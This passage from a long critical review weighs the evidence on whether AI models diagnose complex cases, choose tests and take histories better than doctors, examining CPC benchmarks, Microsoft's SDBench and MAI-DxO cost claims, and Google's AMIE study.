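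The researchers interviewed five of the doctors to find out why they did worse than the model. Doctors tended to stick to the list they had already written, and the study design may have made this worse by having them commit to an answer before they saw the model's. Several had also steered the model toward wrong answers with their follow-up questions. They wanted the model to flag uncertain answers, which would have helped them decide when to trust it. None had any real training in using it. The result shows that a group of experienced doctors in 2023 did not get the full benefit of the model's accuracy. It does not show that doctors must always lower an AI's score, since better design might fix some of these problems.

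### Why doctors score so low on these cases

The difficulty of the cases explains most of why doctors were right only 16% or 24% of the time. The *New England Journal of Medicine* picks CPC cases because they involve rare diseases or strange forms of common ones. McDuff and colleagues call them puzzles and warn against applying the results to the patients doctors see every day.

Doctors do far better on ordinary patients. Hager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, had four hospital doctors diagnose 80 real patients from their full hospital records. The three German doctors, who were still in training, averaged 87.5%, and a more senior American scored 92.5%. The doctors beat the LLMs, which were all older open models such as Llama 2, by 16 to 25 points. Current models would surely do better. But when doctors are right nine times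 in ten, even a perfect AI can beat them by only about ten points, so the ratio from the CPC cases is unlikely to hold in a general hospital ward.

Top-1 and top-10 accuracy on CPC cases also do not measure how often a doctor or an AI would suggest a rare disease for a healthy patient, because the test includes no healthy patients. Every patient in the series had a condition worth publishing, so a doctor or an AI that always suggests a rare disease will often be right. In a family practice, the same habit would send people with ordinary headaches for brain scans.

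The results by specialty give limited support to the idea that the internists did badly because so many cases lay outside their field. Only 159 of the 302 cases were in internal medicine, and the rest included 42 in neurology and 33 in pediatrics. Working from memory, the doctors put the correct diagnosis first in 15.5% of the internal medicine cases, no better than their overall score, and in 17.1% of the neurology cases. They did much worse only in pediatrics, at 6.1%. Still, internal medicine is a huge field that includes heart disease, cancer and infections, and in practice a general internist with a patient like one of these would often call a specialist.

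Each CPC report prints the reasoning of the expert who discussed the case, so the experts' accuracy can be measured too. In the first version of their paper, Buckley and colleagues compared those experts with o3 on cases from the 2000s and 2010s. The experts scored 86% and o3 87%. These figures must refer to naming the correct diagnosis anywhere in the discussion or list, which is easier than putting it first. The experts could also raise their chances by naming many diagnoses. *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid* (Ríos-Hoyo, Shan and colleagues, 2024) counted an average of almost 17 per expert discussion across 75 such cases.

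o3 did about as well as an expert picked by the hospital who had time to prepare, so the headline comparison does not mean that it surpassed everything medicine can do with a hard case. Matching such an expert may matter more to patients than beating one would, since very few people with a rare disease ever get a leading specialist to spend days on their file. The word "doctors" in the headlines is open to fair objection because it covers both the internist working from memory and the expert at the conference.

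### Dr. CaBot

Buckley and colleagues also tested whether AI could both name a diagnosis and argue for it, as the expert does. Their paper is now titled *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*. Their system, Dr. CaBot, is named after Richard Cabot, the physician who started the conferences. It runs on o3, looks at how experts discussed two similar cases, and searches about 1.6 million summaries of medical papers before it writes its own discussion.

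Five internal medicine physicians, three of them still in training, read 62 discussions, half by Dr. CaBot and half by the original experts, without knowing which was which. They identified the source correctly in 16 of the 62. Random guessing would have got about 31 right, so the physicians often mistook the AI for the expert or the expert for the AI. They also rated Dr. CaBot higher on the quality of its list of possible diagnoses, its justifications, its citations and how well it held a reader's interest.

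The researchers had told the system to imitate the experts' style, so it is not very surprising that it passed for one of them. The quality ratings are more interesting, but they measure how convincing five readers found the writing. A convincing argument for the wrong diagnosis is worse than a clumsy one because a doctor is less likely to catch the error. In October 2025 the journal printed a diagnosis by Dr. CaBot alongside a human expert's, the first by an AI in the series. Harvard Medical School said at the time that the system was not yet ready for the clinic.

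### Could the models have remembered the answers?

The CPC reports are published with their answers, and LLMs are trained on large amounts of published text. A model might therefore reproduce an answer from its training data, whereas a doctor has to work it out.

McDuff and colleagues could check directly whether the model had seen the cases in training, because Google has its own training data. They searched it for any run of 512 characters that also appeared in one of the cases. They found at least one match for 51 of the 302 cases (16.9%), but none for cases from 2022 or 2023. On those newer cases, the model put the correct diagnosis first 35.4% of the time, compared with 29.2% overall, though its top-10 score fell by about four points. (The paper's table lists 56 cases in this group, but the percentages fit only 65, the number of cases it reports from 2022 on.) If the model had relied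 on memorized cases, it should have put the correct diagnosis first less often on the newer ones. The search would have missed a blog post that retold a case in other words, but such a post could not have helped with cases from after the model's training.

Buckley and colleagues could not inspect OpenAI's training data, so they compared o3's results on cases published before and after May 31, 2024, when that data ends, and found similar performance. This is reassuring, but the newer group can contain only about 30 cases, because the journal publishes three or four of them a month and the set ends in February 2025. With 30 cases, a score of 60% has a margin of error of roughly 17 points. Memory could therefore have added several points to o3's score without showing up in this check, though it could hardly account for a 36-point lead.

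### Early in a case

In a CPC case, other doctors have already gathered and sorted the facts. To see how much o3 depends on that work, Buckley and colleagues divided each case into events, such as a patient's three months at home before admission, and gave them to the model in order. The cases had about eight events on average, and the model made a new list of possible diagnoses at up to five points in each case.

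After the first event, o3's list included the correct diagnosis in only 27% of cases. By the fifth, that figure had risen by 28 percentage points. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that is not a reasoning model, started at 24% but gained only 15 points. So o3 was barely better than GPT-4o when it had few facts, and its advantage came from putting many facts together.

Other researchers found something similar in *Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis*, which tested models on a different set of 104 complex cases, revealed in stages. With only the patient's account and the physical examination, the best model named the correct diagnosis in 42.2% of cases. When the models also had basic blood tests and scans, the best score was 55.9%.

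These results give critics of the JAMA article some support for arguing that AI looks good because doctors have done the groundwork. The low scores show that the 60% is a poor guide to how AI would do at a patient's first visit. But neither test had doctors make a diagnosis from the same early facts, so the results don't show that doctors would do better. Sometimes nobody can tell what is wrong from the first event, because the sign that would settle it has not appeared yet.

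Another experiment by Buckley and colleagues counts against the strongest version of the objection. Much of the skill in a written case lies in choosing which normal findings to include, since a phrase like "no swollen lymph nodes" shows that somebody thought they were worth checking for. When the researchers removed the important normal findings, top-1 accuracy fell by only two or three percentage points on average, so the models were not simply relying on this kind of hint from the editor.

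### Images

o3 did less well when it had to look at pictures. It scored 76% across the text tasks that Buckley and colleagues gave it and 67% across the tasks with images. The tasks differed in more than the images, and many were multiple choice, so the nine-point drop is only a rough guide. Dr. CaBot's results varied by field. It got 79% of questions about skin images right and 76% of those about tissue under a microscope, but only 58% in cardiology and between 58% and 67% in radiology.

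*Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026), which includes Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, also found that radiology was the weakest of eight specialties for three of the model versions. GPT-5 did better in radiology when it had more time to reason. These results do not contradict the JAMA article, which already treats radiology as an exception. But they matter for complex diagnosis in general, because a doctor working on a hard case will often want to look at the scan as well as read the report.

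### Patients whom nobody had diagnosed

The best evidence that these abilities extend beyond teaching cases comes from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US research program for patients who remain undiagnosed after extensive testing. In the later version of their paper, Buckley and colleagues gave Dr. CaBot, now running on GPT-5.4, the referral letters of 72 such patients. These letters are closer to real practice than a CPC case because doctors wrote them to get help rather than to teach.

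The system named the specific disease or gene in 46 of the 72 cases (64%) and ranked the correct diagnosis first in 35 (49%). That would be a remarkable result for patients who had already spent years without an answer.

Two details make the result less impressive. Only 26 of the patients had a diagnosis from a full evaluation by the network. For the other 46, "correct" means the system agreed with the network's leading theory, which might be wrong. Many of the letters also already mentioned the diagnosis, presumably as one possibility among others. Of the 26 cases where the letter did not mention it, the system ranked the correct diagnosis first in six (23%). Picking the right suggestion out of a long letter is useful, since the referring doctors had evidently not settled on it, but it is easier than thinking of a disease nobody had raised.

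For six of the 26 patients, the AI still used a letter to produce a diagnosis that their own doctors had not written down. The study had no comparison group of doctors reading the same letters, so it doesn't show whether a good geneticist would have found more.

LLMs may not be the best software for diagnosing complex cases. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* tested seven LLMs on 5,213 published cases of genetic disease. The best LLM ranked the correct disease first in 23.6% of cases. Exomiser, an older program that specialists use to rank genetic diseases, did so in 35.5% using the same lists of symptoms. The test may understate how well LLMs would do with a referral letter, because they work best with a full account of the case, while a bare list of symptoms suits a program like Exomiser. The result weakens the case for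 using LLMs to diagnose genetic disease, but it doesn't support relying on unaided doctors, since Exomiser is also software.

### The 83 studies the authors set aside

The broadest evidence against the JAMA article is a 2025 meta-analysis by Takita, Kabata and colleagues, *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison*. It pooled 83 studies of AI diagnosis from June 2018 to June 2024 and found an average accuracy of 52.1%.

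In the study, doctors were 9.9 percentage points more accurate than AI overall, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 points less accurate to 22 points more accurate. Summaries usually describe this as no significant difference. AI was about as accurate as non-expert doctors but 15.8 points less accurate than experts, a statistically significant difference.

Emanuel and his co-authors are right that 80 of the 83 studies used older versions of ChatGPT. The other three also used older models, so the objection applies to all 83. One tested Google's PaLM 2, one by Hager and colleagues tested open models, and one compared GPT-4o with two rivals from early 2024. The review also ended too early to include any reasoning models.

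Newer models have scored much higher than older ones on complex cases. Ríos-Hoyo and colleagues, whose work is among the 83 studies, found that GPT-4 put the correct diagnosis first in 22% of 75 Massachusetts General cases, and GPT-3.5 in 20%. o3 later reached 60% on cases from the same series. The graders and the exact cases differed, but an average based mostly on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 is weak evidence of how well later models perform.

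The meta-analysis deserves little weight for other reasons too. Only 17 of its 83 studies compared AI with doctors. Takita and colleagues judged 63 of the 83 to be at high risk of bias, often because the test was small or nobody knew whether the model had seen the cases in training. *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries* adds that most of the studies did not report their instructions to the models in a standard way, so nobody can tell how much poor instructions lowered the scores. This supports the JAMA article's complaint that researchers often test models badly.

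But some of the unfavorable evidence is recent, and the age of the models cannot explain it away.

### The test of 21 models

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 LLMs, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, on 29 vignettes from the MSD Manual, a medical reference. Each vignette presents a case in steps, with questions about the differential diagnosis, then tests, the final diagnosis and treatment.

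The models were much better at reaching a final diagnosis than at listing the possible diagnoses at the start of a case. According to *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, the announcement of the study by the hospital system Mass General Brigham, all of them got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time when they had the full information, but failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. The paper says only that the failure rate for differentials often exceeded 80%. Marc Succi, who led the work, concluded that such models are not ready for use without supervision.

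Differences in scoring explain most of the apparent conflict between this result and o3's 84% rate of including the correct diagnosis in its first ten. In the CPC test, a list counts as correct if the right disease is anywhere on it, whatever else it contains. Rao and colleagues asked the models to select every condition that belonged in the differential, and counted an answer as a failure if it missed one or included one that didn't belong.

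Such a rule produces high failure rates even when the answers are fairly good. If a question has ten possible conditions and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time, with independent mistakes, it will get all ten right on only about 20% of questions, a failure rate of 80%. On Rao and colleagues' other measure, which gives credit for partly correct answers, the models' overall accuracy was between 81% and 90%. Differentials were still the weakest part by that measure, about 20 points below final diagnoses, but the 80% figure makes this weakness look far worse than it is.

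The researchers also held the models back by leaving optional reasoning settings off and turning off web search. A single student graded each answer. The researchers say they did not design the study to compare AI with clinicians, and no doctors took the test, so nobody knows how often a practicing doctor would select exactly the conditions in the MSD Manual's answer key. I doubt it would happen often, given how much experienced doctors disagree about what belongs on such a list.

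The study therefore does not show that doctors are better at differentials, but it remains useful because it points out what the CPC scores leave out. A list of ten diagnoses that contains the right disease and nine bad guesses gets full marks for top-10 accuracy, but a doctor or an AI acting on it would order a lot of useless tests. In both Rao and colleagues' study and the o3 experiment, the models were weakest at the open-ended start of a case.

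### Models from late 2026

None of the models discussed so far is among the strongest now available. *KlinikeBench* (2026) tested 31 models on 333 clinical tasks that required questioning the patient and using tools as well as making a diagnosis. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 both got the diagnosis right 90.7% of the time, compared with an average of 73.6% for all 31 models.

Claude Opus 5 had the best score for completing a whole task correctly at the first attempt, at only 29.4%. It covered almost 90% of the questions it had to ask but used all the required tools in only 44% of tasks. Requiring every part of a task to be right lowers scores, as it did in the test of 21 models. But the failures were at least partly due to missed steps that a careful clinician would not want to skip, and a model that skips them may have reached the right diagnosis by a shortcut that will not always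 work.

*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) comes closest to comparing doctors and current models on the same cases. It used about 150 primary care cases and scored how well each side planned the steps toward a diagnosis, from 0 to 100. Claude Opus scored 90.3, GPT 80.5 and Gemini 72.1, while the doctors averaged 66.9. The models' lead is smaller than on the CPC cases, which makes sense for more ordinary illnesses, and it varies widely by model, from 5.2 points for Gemini to 23.4 for Claude Opus.

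## Does AI choose tests better and at lower cost?

In simulated cases that require asking questions and ordering tests, AI reaches the correct diagnosis far more often than generalist doctors do. The evidence that it also spends less is weaker. The widely repeated saving of 19.1% comes from one setting of a Microsoft system that kept track of its spending. Without that system, the same underlying model spent more than two and a half times as much as the doctors did.

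Almost all of this evidence comes from Microsoft, which has published two versions of one experiment. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, which is the source of the figures in the JAMA article. The second appeared in *Science* on October 22, 2026, two months after the JAMA article.

### How the simulation works

Nori and colleagues took 304 consecutive CPC cases published between 2017 and 2025. Microsoft turned each case into an exchange in which the doctor or AI has to request facts instead of reading the whole account. It named the collection the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, or **SDBench**.

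Each case opens with two or three sentences. In one, a 29-year-old woman is in the hospital with a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around a tonsil. Antibiotics have not helped. The doctor or the AI can then ask questions and order tests, and naming a diagnosis ends the case.

The replies come from a **gatekeeper**, OpenAI's o4-mini model, which has the complete case file, including the final diagnosis. It reveals a finding only in response to a request that would have produced that finding in a clinic. For example, it gives the numbers for a complete blood count but rejects a request for "blood work" as too vague. It does not interpret results or give hints.

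A published case includes results only for the tests the hospital ran, and in early trials doctors and models kept asking for others. At first the gatekeeper replied that these results were not available, but this revealed that the doctor or model was on the wrong track. The researchers then had it invent plausible results that fitted the rest of the case, without saying they were invented. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies and flagged eight as possible problems, but after discussing them decided that none had given away the diagnosis.

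An LLM judge, o3, compares the final answer with the published diagnosis and scores it from one to five. A five means the answer matches the diagnosis or is more specific. A four means the disease is right but a minor detail is wrong or missing, so treatment would hardly change. A three means the answer names the right kind of disease but gets its cause wrong. Only scores of four or five count as correct.

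Microsoft's main results also used o3, so the model was grading its own answers. Microsoft's physicians checked 112 of the grades, half for the AI's diagnoses and half for the doctors'. They disagreed with five and thought four of those were too strict. This agreement is closer than Buckley and colleagues got with their LLM judge, so grading is less of a concern here than for the 60% figure.

The cost of a case is the price of every test ordered plus $300 for each doctor visit. Consecutive questions count as one visit, which ends when a test is ordered. A language model converts each test into US billing codes and looks up the codes in a price table that one large US health system published in 2023. It found a code for more than 98% of tests and estimated a price for the rest.

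### One model in five roles

Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or **MAI-DxO**, is a layer of instructions and software around an existing LLM. The LLM plays all five members of a panel of doctors:

- **Dr. Hypothesis** keeps a list of the three likeliest conditions and updates their probabilities after each finding.
- **Dr. Test-Chooser** picks up to three tests that would best tell those conditions apart.
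- **Dr. Challenger** looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and suggests tests that could disprove it.
- **Dr. Stewardship** proposes cheaper tests where they would be just as informative, and vetoes expensive ones that are unlikely to help.
- **Dr. Checklist** makes sure that the test names are valid and that the panel's reasoning is consistent.

After a debate, the panel asks questions, orders tests or, if it is certain enough, commits to a diagnosis. In the budget setting, it also sees estimates of its spending so far and the cost of each proposed test, and can then cancel a test. The most expensive setting, the ensemble, runs several panels on the same case and has another panel choose among their answers.

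One of the researchers' examples shows how the panel can save money. A patient in the hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. o3 by itself settled on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and an EEG, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. In MAI-DxO, Dr. Hypothesis raised the possibility of a poison inside the hospital in the first round. The panel asked about hand sanitizer, the patient admitted drinking it, and a blood test for toxic alcohols confirmed the diagnosis, for a total cost of $795.

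In SDBench, asking good questions costs little, and the computing costs about 15 cents a case. Tests and visits account for nearly all the spending.

### The results and the 19.1%

Microsoft recruited 21 doctors in the US and the UK, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They exchanged text messages with the same gatekeeper as the AI and could order as many tests as they liked. Microsoft gave them only the 56 most recent cases, which it had kept from the team that built MAI-DxO.

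The doctors made 764 diagnoses in total. On average, they spent just under 12 minutes on a case, asked 6.6 questions and ordered 7.2 tests. They were right 19.9% of the time, and the best doctor reached 41%.

| Who worked on the case | Correct diagnosis | Average cost per case | Cost per correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 | $14,900 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 | $5,600 |
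| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 | $10,000 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 | $3,000 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 | $5,800 |
| MAI-DxO, ensemble | 85.5% | $7,184 | $8,400 |

All three MAI-DxO rows use o3 as the underlying model. The last column is the average cost divided by the share of correct diagnoses.

The GPT-4o result may best support the argument by Emanuel and his co-authors. With a short, plain prompt, this ordinary model was right more often than the best doctor, at a slightly lower cost than the average doctor. The case that AI can beat generalists at this exercise without costing more therefore doesn't depend on Microsoft's own system.

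The 19.1% saving in the JAMA article is the drop from $2,963 to $2,396, so it comes from the budget setting, one of the settings most favorable to the AI. (Nori and colleagues also give the lower figure as $2,397.) Without a budget, MAI-DxO cost 60% more than the doctors, and the ensemble cost 142% more.

The doctors' average cost is for 56 cases and the AI's is for all 304, which probably affects the comparison a little. Nori and colleagues also give a cost of $5,084 for MAI-DxO on the 56 cases alone, apparently without a budget, which is 7% higher than for the full set. If the cost with a budget rose by the same proportion, the saving would shrink from 19% to about 13%.

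A difference in procedure favored the doctors instead. They made one request at a time, while the AI could ask several questions or order several tests at once. When the researchers restricted MAI-DxO to single requests on the 56 cases, its cost fell by 21% and its accuracy stayed the same. Adjusting for both differences gives a saving of about 32%. These calculations are rough, but they suggest that the cost comparison wasn't biased against the doctors and that the figure of 19.1% is more precise than the evidence supports.

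It matters more that the AI had price information. Nori and colleagues describe a budget tracker for MAI-DxO and nothing similar for the doctors, and the saving disappears when the AI has no tracker either. Doctors with a running total might well have spent less too. The experiment usefully shows that an AI told to economize can do so while remaining very accurate. It does not show that an AI without that instruction spends less than a doctor, and o3's $7,850 suggests that a strong model without cost controls will order a great many tests.

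The JAMA article gives a testing budget of $8,000, but Nori and colleagues mention no such limit when they describe the budget setting. The figure may be a loose reference to the most expensive results, since o3 alone and the ensemble both cost between $7,000 and $8,000. The figure was unnecessary, because the AI was already four times as accurate as the doctors in the $2,396 setting.

Microsoft's publicity also put results from different settings side by side. In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (2025) announced a score of up to 85% and said the system reached the correct diagnosis more cost-effectively than physicians. Both statements are defensible, but at the setting that scored 85%, the system spent more than twice as much per case as the doctors. It was more cost-effective only in that it produced more correct diagnoses per dollar.

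### What a correct diagnosis costs

Cost per correct diagnosis is a better measure than the average bill, because cheap tests have little value if they don't lead to a correct diagnosis. By this measure, the AI's advantage is much larger than 19.1%. Each correct diagnosis cost about $14,900 for the doctors, $10,000 for o3 alone, and $3,000 for MAI-DxO with a budget, a fifth of the doctors' figure.

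But the calculation doesn't count partial success. A family doctor who rules out the common causes and sends the patient to the right specialist has done something useful, even if the doctor's best guess is wrong. Counting this would make the doctors look better. The calculation also leaves out what happens after a mistake, such as months of treatment for a disease the patient doesn't have. Since the doctors were wrong four times out of five, including those consequences would make them look worse.

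The last few points of accuracy are also expensive, which the averages don't show. Moving from the budget setting to the ensemble costs an extra $4,788 per case and solves 5.6 more cases in every hundred, or roughly $85,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. That might be worth spending to diagnose a curable cancer, but few insurers would pay it for a condition with no treatment.

Nori and colleagues call their cost estimates first-order approximations. The estimates leave out physicians' time reporting on tests, equipment upkeep and patients' travel. Prices also vary between regions, hospitals and insurers. These omissions probably affect the AI's and the doctors' totals in much the same way, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either dollar amount.

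A test's price is a poor measure of what it does to the patient. A biopsy can cause bleeding, and a slow test can be useless in an emergency even if it is cheap. The researchers say a practical system would have to consider factors such as invasiveness, risk, discomfort and waiting times. MAI-DxO's budget covers only money, so two plans with the same price count as equal even if only one includes a kidney biopsy.

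Like the other tests built on CPC cases, SDBench includes no healthy patients. This limits any claim about saving money in ordinary care, where much of the waste comes from testing people who turn out to have nothing serious. A panel of tests that is economical for a patient with a rare disease could be wasteful for someone who is only tired.

### Is the AI better at choosing tests, or just at diagnosis?

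SDBench scores the final diagnosis and the total cost, but not the choice of each test. A high score could therefore come from knowing more medicine as well as from choosing tests well.

A comparison with the earlier experiments suggests that test choice played a part. o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of CPC cases when given the whole written account, but reached 78.6% in SDBench, even though it started with only a couple of sentences. The written account stops before the decisive test, whereas in SDBench the AI can order that test if it thinks of the disease. The doctors in SDBench could order it too, but they scored 19.9%, only slightly above the 15.9% that McDuff and colleagues' internists scored from memory. o3 therefore seems to have gained much more than the doctors from being able to order tests, though the comparison is only suggestive because the cases, doctors and graders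 all differed.

Some of the exercise is easier than hospital work for anyone who asks the right questions. Nori and colleagues printed the transcript of a case published in June 2025, about a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling. When MAI-DxO asked whether she had had any scans in the past few months, the gatekeeper gave the findings of two CT scans and an MRI. These scans added nothing to the bill, which includes only tests that a doctor or the AI orders. Asking for earlier scans is good practice, and the human doctors were free to do the same, but some of the AI's savings may have come from results that another hospital department had already paid for.

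In the same transcript, the invented results affected which diagnosis the panel pursued. The panel first suspected IgG4-related disease, an inflammatory disorder, and ordered a blood test for it. The gatekeeper made up a normal result, so the panel moved on to Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder in which certain immune cells build up in the organs. The panel named the biopsy and X-ray findings that would support this diagnosis and ordered both tests. The gatekeeper then invented results that matched those findings.

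With a real patient, the biopsy needle might have missed the diseased tissue, or the pathologist might have been unsure what the sample showed. The gatekeeper has the correct diagnosis and must keep the results it invents consistent with it, so those results probably indicate the diagnosis more clearly than real ones would. This helps anyone already considering the right disease, which in SDBench was usually the AI. It also means that reaching a diagnosis takes fewer steps and costs less than it would in a hospital.

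The gatekeeper described scans in words as well, so the AI never had to look at one.

### Doctors without books or colleagues

The best-known criticism, raised by the technology news site The Stack, is that the doctors could not consult search engines, textbooks, colleagues or specialists. Microsoft banned outside help mainly because the cases are online, so a doctor could have found the answer by searching for the symptoms. Other reasons were that search engines now add AI-written answers and that the researchers wanted to measure the doctors' own knowledge.

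Those are sensible reasons for the ban, but in practice a generalist would refer many of these patients to specialists, who would choose the more advanced tests. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this, and they ask but don't settle whether such an AI should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital team.

This affects the cost comparison as much as the accuracy comparison. The $2,963 is what generalists spent on cases they would normally refer to someone else partway through. A referral would have raised the cost but also made a correct diagnosis more likely. A more natural benchmark is the care at the hospital that eventually diagnosed these patients. Adding up everything the hospital ordered for each patient, at the same prices, would show whether MAI-DxO is cheaper than the care that led to the diagnosis.

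### The version published in *Science*

The 2026 version deals with part of this objection. The Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) gives the new scores on the 304 cases. Doctors working without references were right 22% of the time, doctors who could use textbooks and internet searches 36%, and MAI-DxO 83%.

The ban on references had exaggerated the AI's lead, but lifting it raised the doctors' score by 14 percentage points, less than a quarter of the original 61-point gap. If some doctors found the published case while searching, their 36% is too high and references account for even less of the gap.

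The doctors in the new comparison were still generalists working alone. According to 박, the technology site TechCrunch made this criticism at the time, noting that a hospital would send such cases to specialists or to several doctors working together. Microsoft has tested generalists with access to a library, but the effect of letting them work with colleagues remains unknown.

Microsoft also tested the system on more ordinary patients, using MIMIC-IV-ED, a database of emergency department records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. According to 박, MAI-DxO got 80% of these cases right and the doctors 47%. This result matters more for the JAMA article's argument than the one on CPC cases, because IT之家 describes the emergency cases as common ones. The AI's lead was 33 points on these cases, down from 47 on the CPC cases.

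The doctors' 47% is surprisingly low for common illnesses. In the study by Hager and colleagues, hospital doctors diagnosed about nine in ten real patients correctly from their full records. Requesting every finding from a gatekeeper is harder than reading a complete file, which may explain much of the difference. An emergency physician's task falls between the two, since nurses and colleagues supply a lot of information without being asked.

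### Stronger models did most of the work

The best results in the new version came from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on TechCrunch's interviews, says that GPT-5 by itself, with a short prompt, solved 78.9% of the complex cases at about $8,400 each. Adding Microsoft's panel, MAI-DxO, raised its accuracy by about four points, to roughly the 83% in the headlines, and lowered the cost by about $3,000 per case.

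GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, gained more accuracy but saved less money, going from 72% to almost 87% at a slightly lower cost. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, rose from 46.4% to nearly 69%, which was still below GPT-5's score without a panel. The choice of model therefore mattered more than the panel, although the panel raised GPT-5.5 from a middling score to the best one Sizov reports.

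The panel reduced costs in the rare-disease cases but hardly changed anything in the emergency cases. There, GPT-5's accuracy and costs were about the same with or without it, and GPT-5.5 scored about 85% either way. Microsoft's researchers say that gains shrink as models approach the highest possible score. That may explain why accuracy didn't improve, but not why costs didn't fall. Perhaps ordinary emergency cases need so few tests that there is little to cut.

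The new cost claims are hard to reconcile. IT之家 reports that Microsoft says its system costs a half or even a third as much as doctors. 박 gives the same fractions but compares it with existing systems. The figures for GPT-5 imply that MAI-DxO spent about $5,400 on a complex case. For IT之家's version to hold at that setting, doctors would have had to spend at least $10,800, but the doctors in the 2025 experiment spent $2,963.

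Microsoft may have based the claim on a cheaper setting, or the doctors who looked things up may have ordered far more tests. Until that is clear, the safer conclusion is that MAI-DxO lowers the estimated cost of GPT-5's tests and visits by about a third on complex cases. Sizov mistakenly describes these costs as the cost of running the AI.

Microsoft plans to give other researchers its evaluation code and its method of estimating prices, according to 박, so they should be able to examine the costs themselves. They could then give doctors the same budget tracker, or add a penalty for risky tests, and see whether MAI-DxO still performs better.

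### The planned hospital study

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. Microsoft will next study MAI-DxO with Beth Israel Deaconess in emergency and other hospital settings. Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health work, told TechCrunch that patients will receive their normal care, including any tests and specialist consultations, and that those who consent will also talk to MAI-DxO. The researchers will then compare its recommendations with the doctors'.

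Under this design, patients will still get every test their doctors order, which protects them and lets the researchers check whether any test MAI-DxO would have skipped found something important. SDBench could not answer that question. The researchers will learn less about tests that only MAI-DxO recommends, since patients will not normally have them. The emergency records in the simulation came from the same hospital, so a good result there would not show how well the system works in places with different patients and record-keeping habits.

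## Does AI take histories, recommend treatment and manage chronic illness better?

In simulated consultations, specialists rate AI's treatment recommendations well above doctors'. AI gets the facts it needs for a diagnosis from patients about as well as doctors do. The evidence on chronic illness is thinner. The trial of real patients that Emanuel and his co-authors cite tested a voice assistant that followed dosing rules the patients' own clinicians had chosen.

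*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* makes its claim about LLMs, but neither the voice assistant nor the Cedars-Sinai system behind the article's urgent care figures was an LLM.

### How AMIE took a history

The three scores for history-taking come from Google's experiment with AMIE, reported in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025). Actors played 159 scripted patients, each of whom had two typed conversations of up to 20 minutes, one with AMIE and one with a primary care doctor, in random order. The actors did not know which was which. The 20 doctors, half in Canada and half in India, had a median of seven years' experience after their training.

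Before each reply, AMIE summarized the case so far, listed possible diagnoses and noted what information was missing. It then drafted an answer with further questions and revised the draft for accuracy, repetition and empathy. Google had trained it for this format with thousands of simulated chats, in which AMIE played the doctor, the patient and a critic given the correct diagnosis.

Three specialists then graded both conversations with each patient. Some of their criteria came from a practical exam of the UK's Royal College of Physicians. Three of these criteria produced the JAMA article's figures of 97% against 50% for the patient's complaint, 88% against 35% for symptoms elsewhere in the body, and 85% against 50% for past medical history.

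Tu and colleagues show these ratings in a chart but don't give the percentages. Their scale had five grades, and "favorable" most likely means that the three specialists' median grade was one of the top two.

Tu and colleagues found that AMIE was no better than the doctors at questioning patients, although the scores seem to show that it was. When AMIE diagnosed the same patients from the doctors' conversations instead of its own, it did about as well as before, and clearly better than the doctors. The doctors had therefore obtained the necessary facts but diagnosed less accurately from them. AMIE and the doctors also drew a similar number of words from the actors playing the patients, and both usually had enough information for a good list of diagnoses within the first ten turns.

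The researchers conclude that AMIE was about equal to the doctors at acquiring information and better at interpreting it. Peter Szolovits, a computer scientist who reviewed the study for *Nature*, agreed in the published *Peer Review File*. The test covers only facts that bear on the diagnosis, so it would not reveal a doctor's failure to ask about a drug allergy. But it is much better evidence than the ratings on whether AI can take a patient's history. It supports the JAMA article's claim that AI "rivals" doctors at this task, but does not show that AI outperforms them.

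The supplement to *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* includes a doctor's and AMIE's conversations with the same scripted patient, a 45-year-old woman who had chest pain two hours earlier. The doctor found out that walking made the pain worse, that she had felt sick, and that one of her brothers had high cholesterol. AMIE's conversation revealed none of this, but it did reveal her gallstones, which the doctor missed. Both conversations revealed that she smoked and that her father had probably had a heart attack in his fifties. A heart problem was at the top of both lists of possible diagnoses.

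AMIE handled the patient better because of what it told her, not because it had taken a fuller history. It explained its reasoning and urged her to get an in-person examination immediately. The doctor wrote, "I've heard enough to know that your problem needs to be escalated," and then told her to go to the emergency room if the pain came back. That is risky advice for someone who may just have had a heart attack.

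### Did the text chat put the doctors at a disadvantage?

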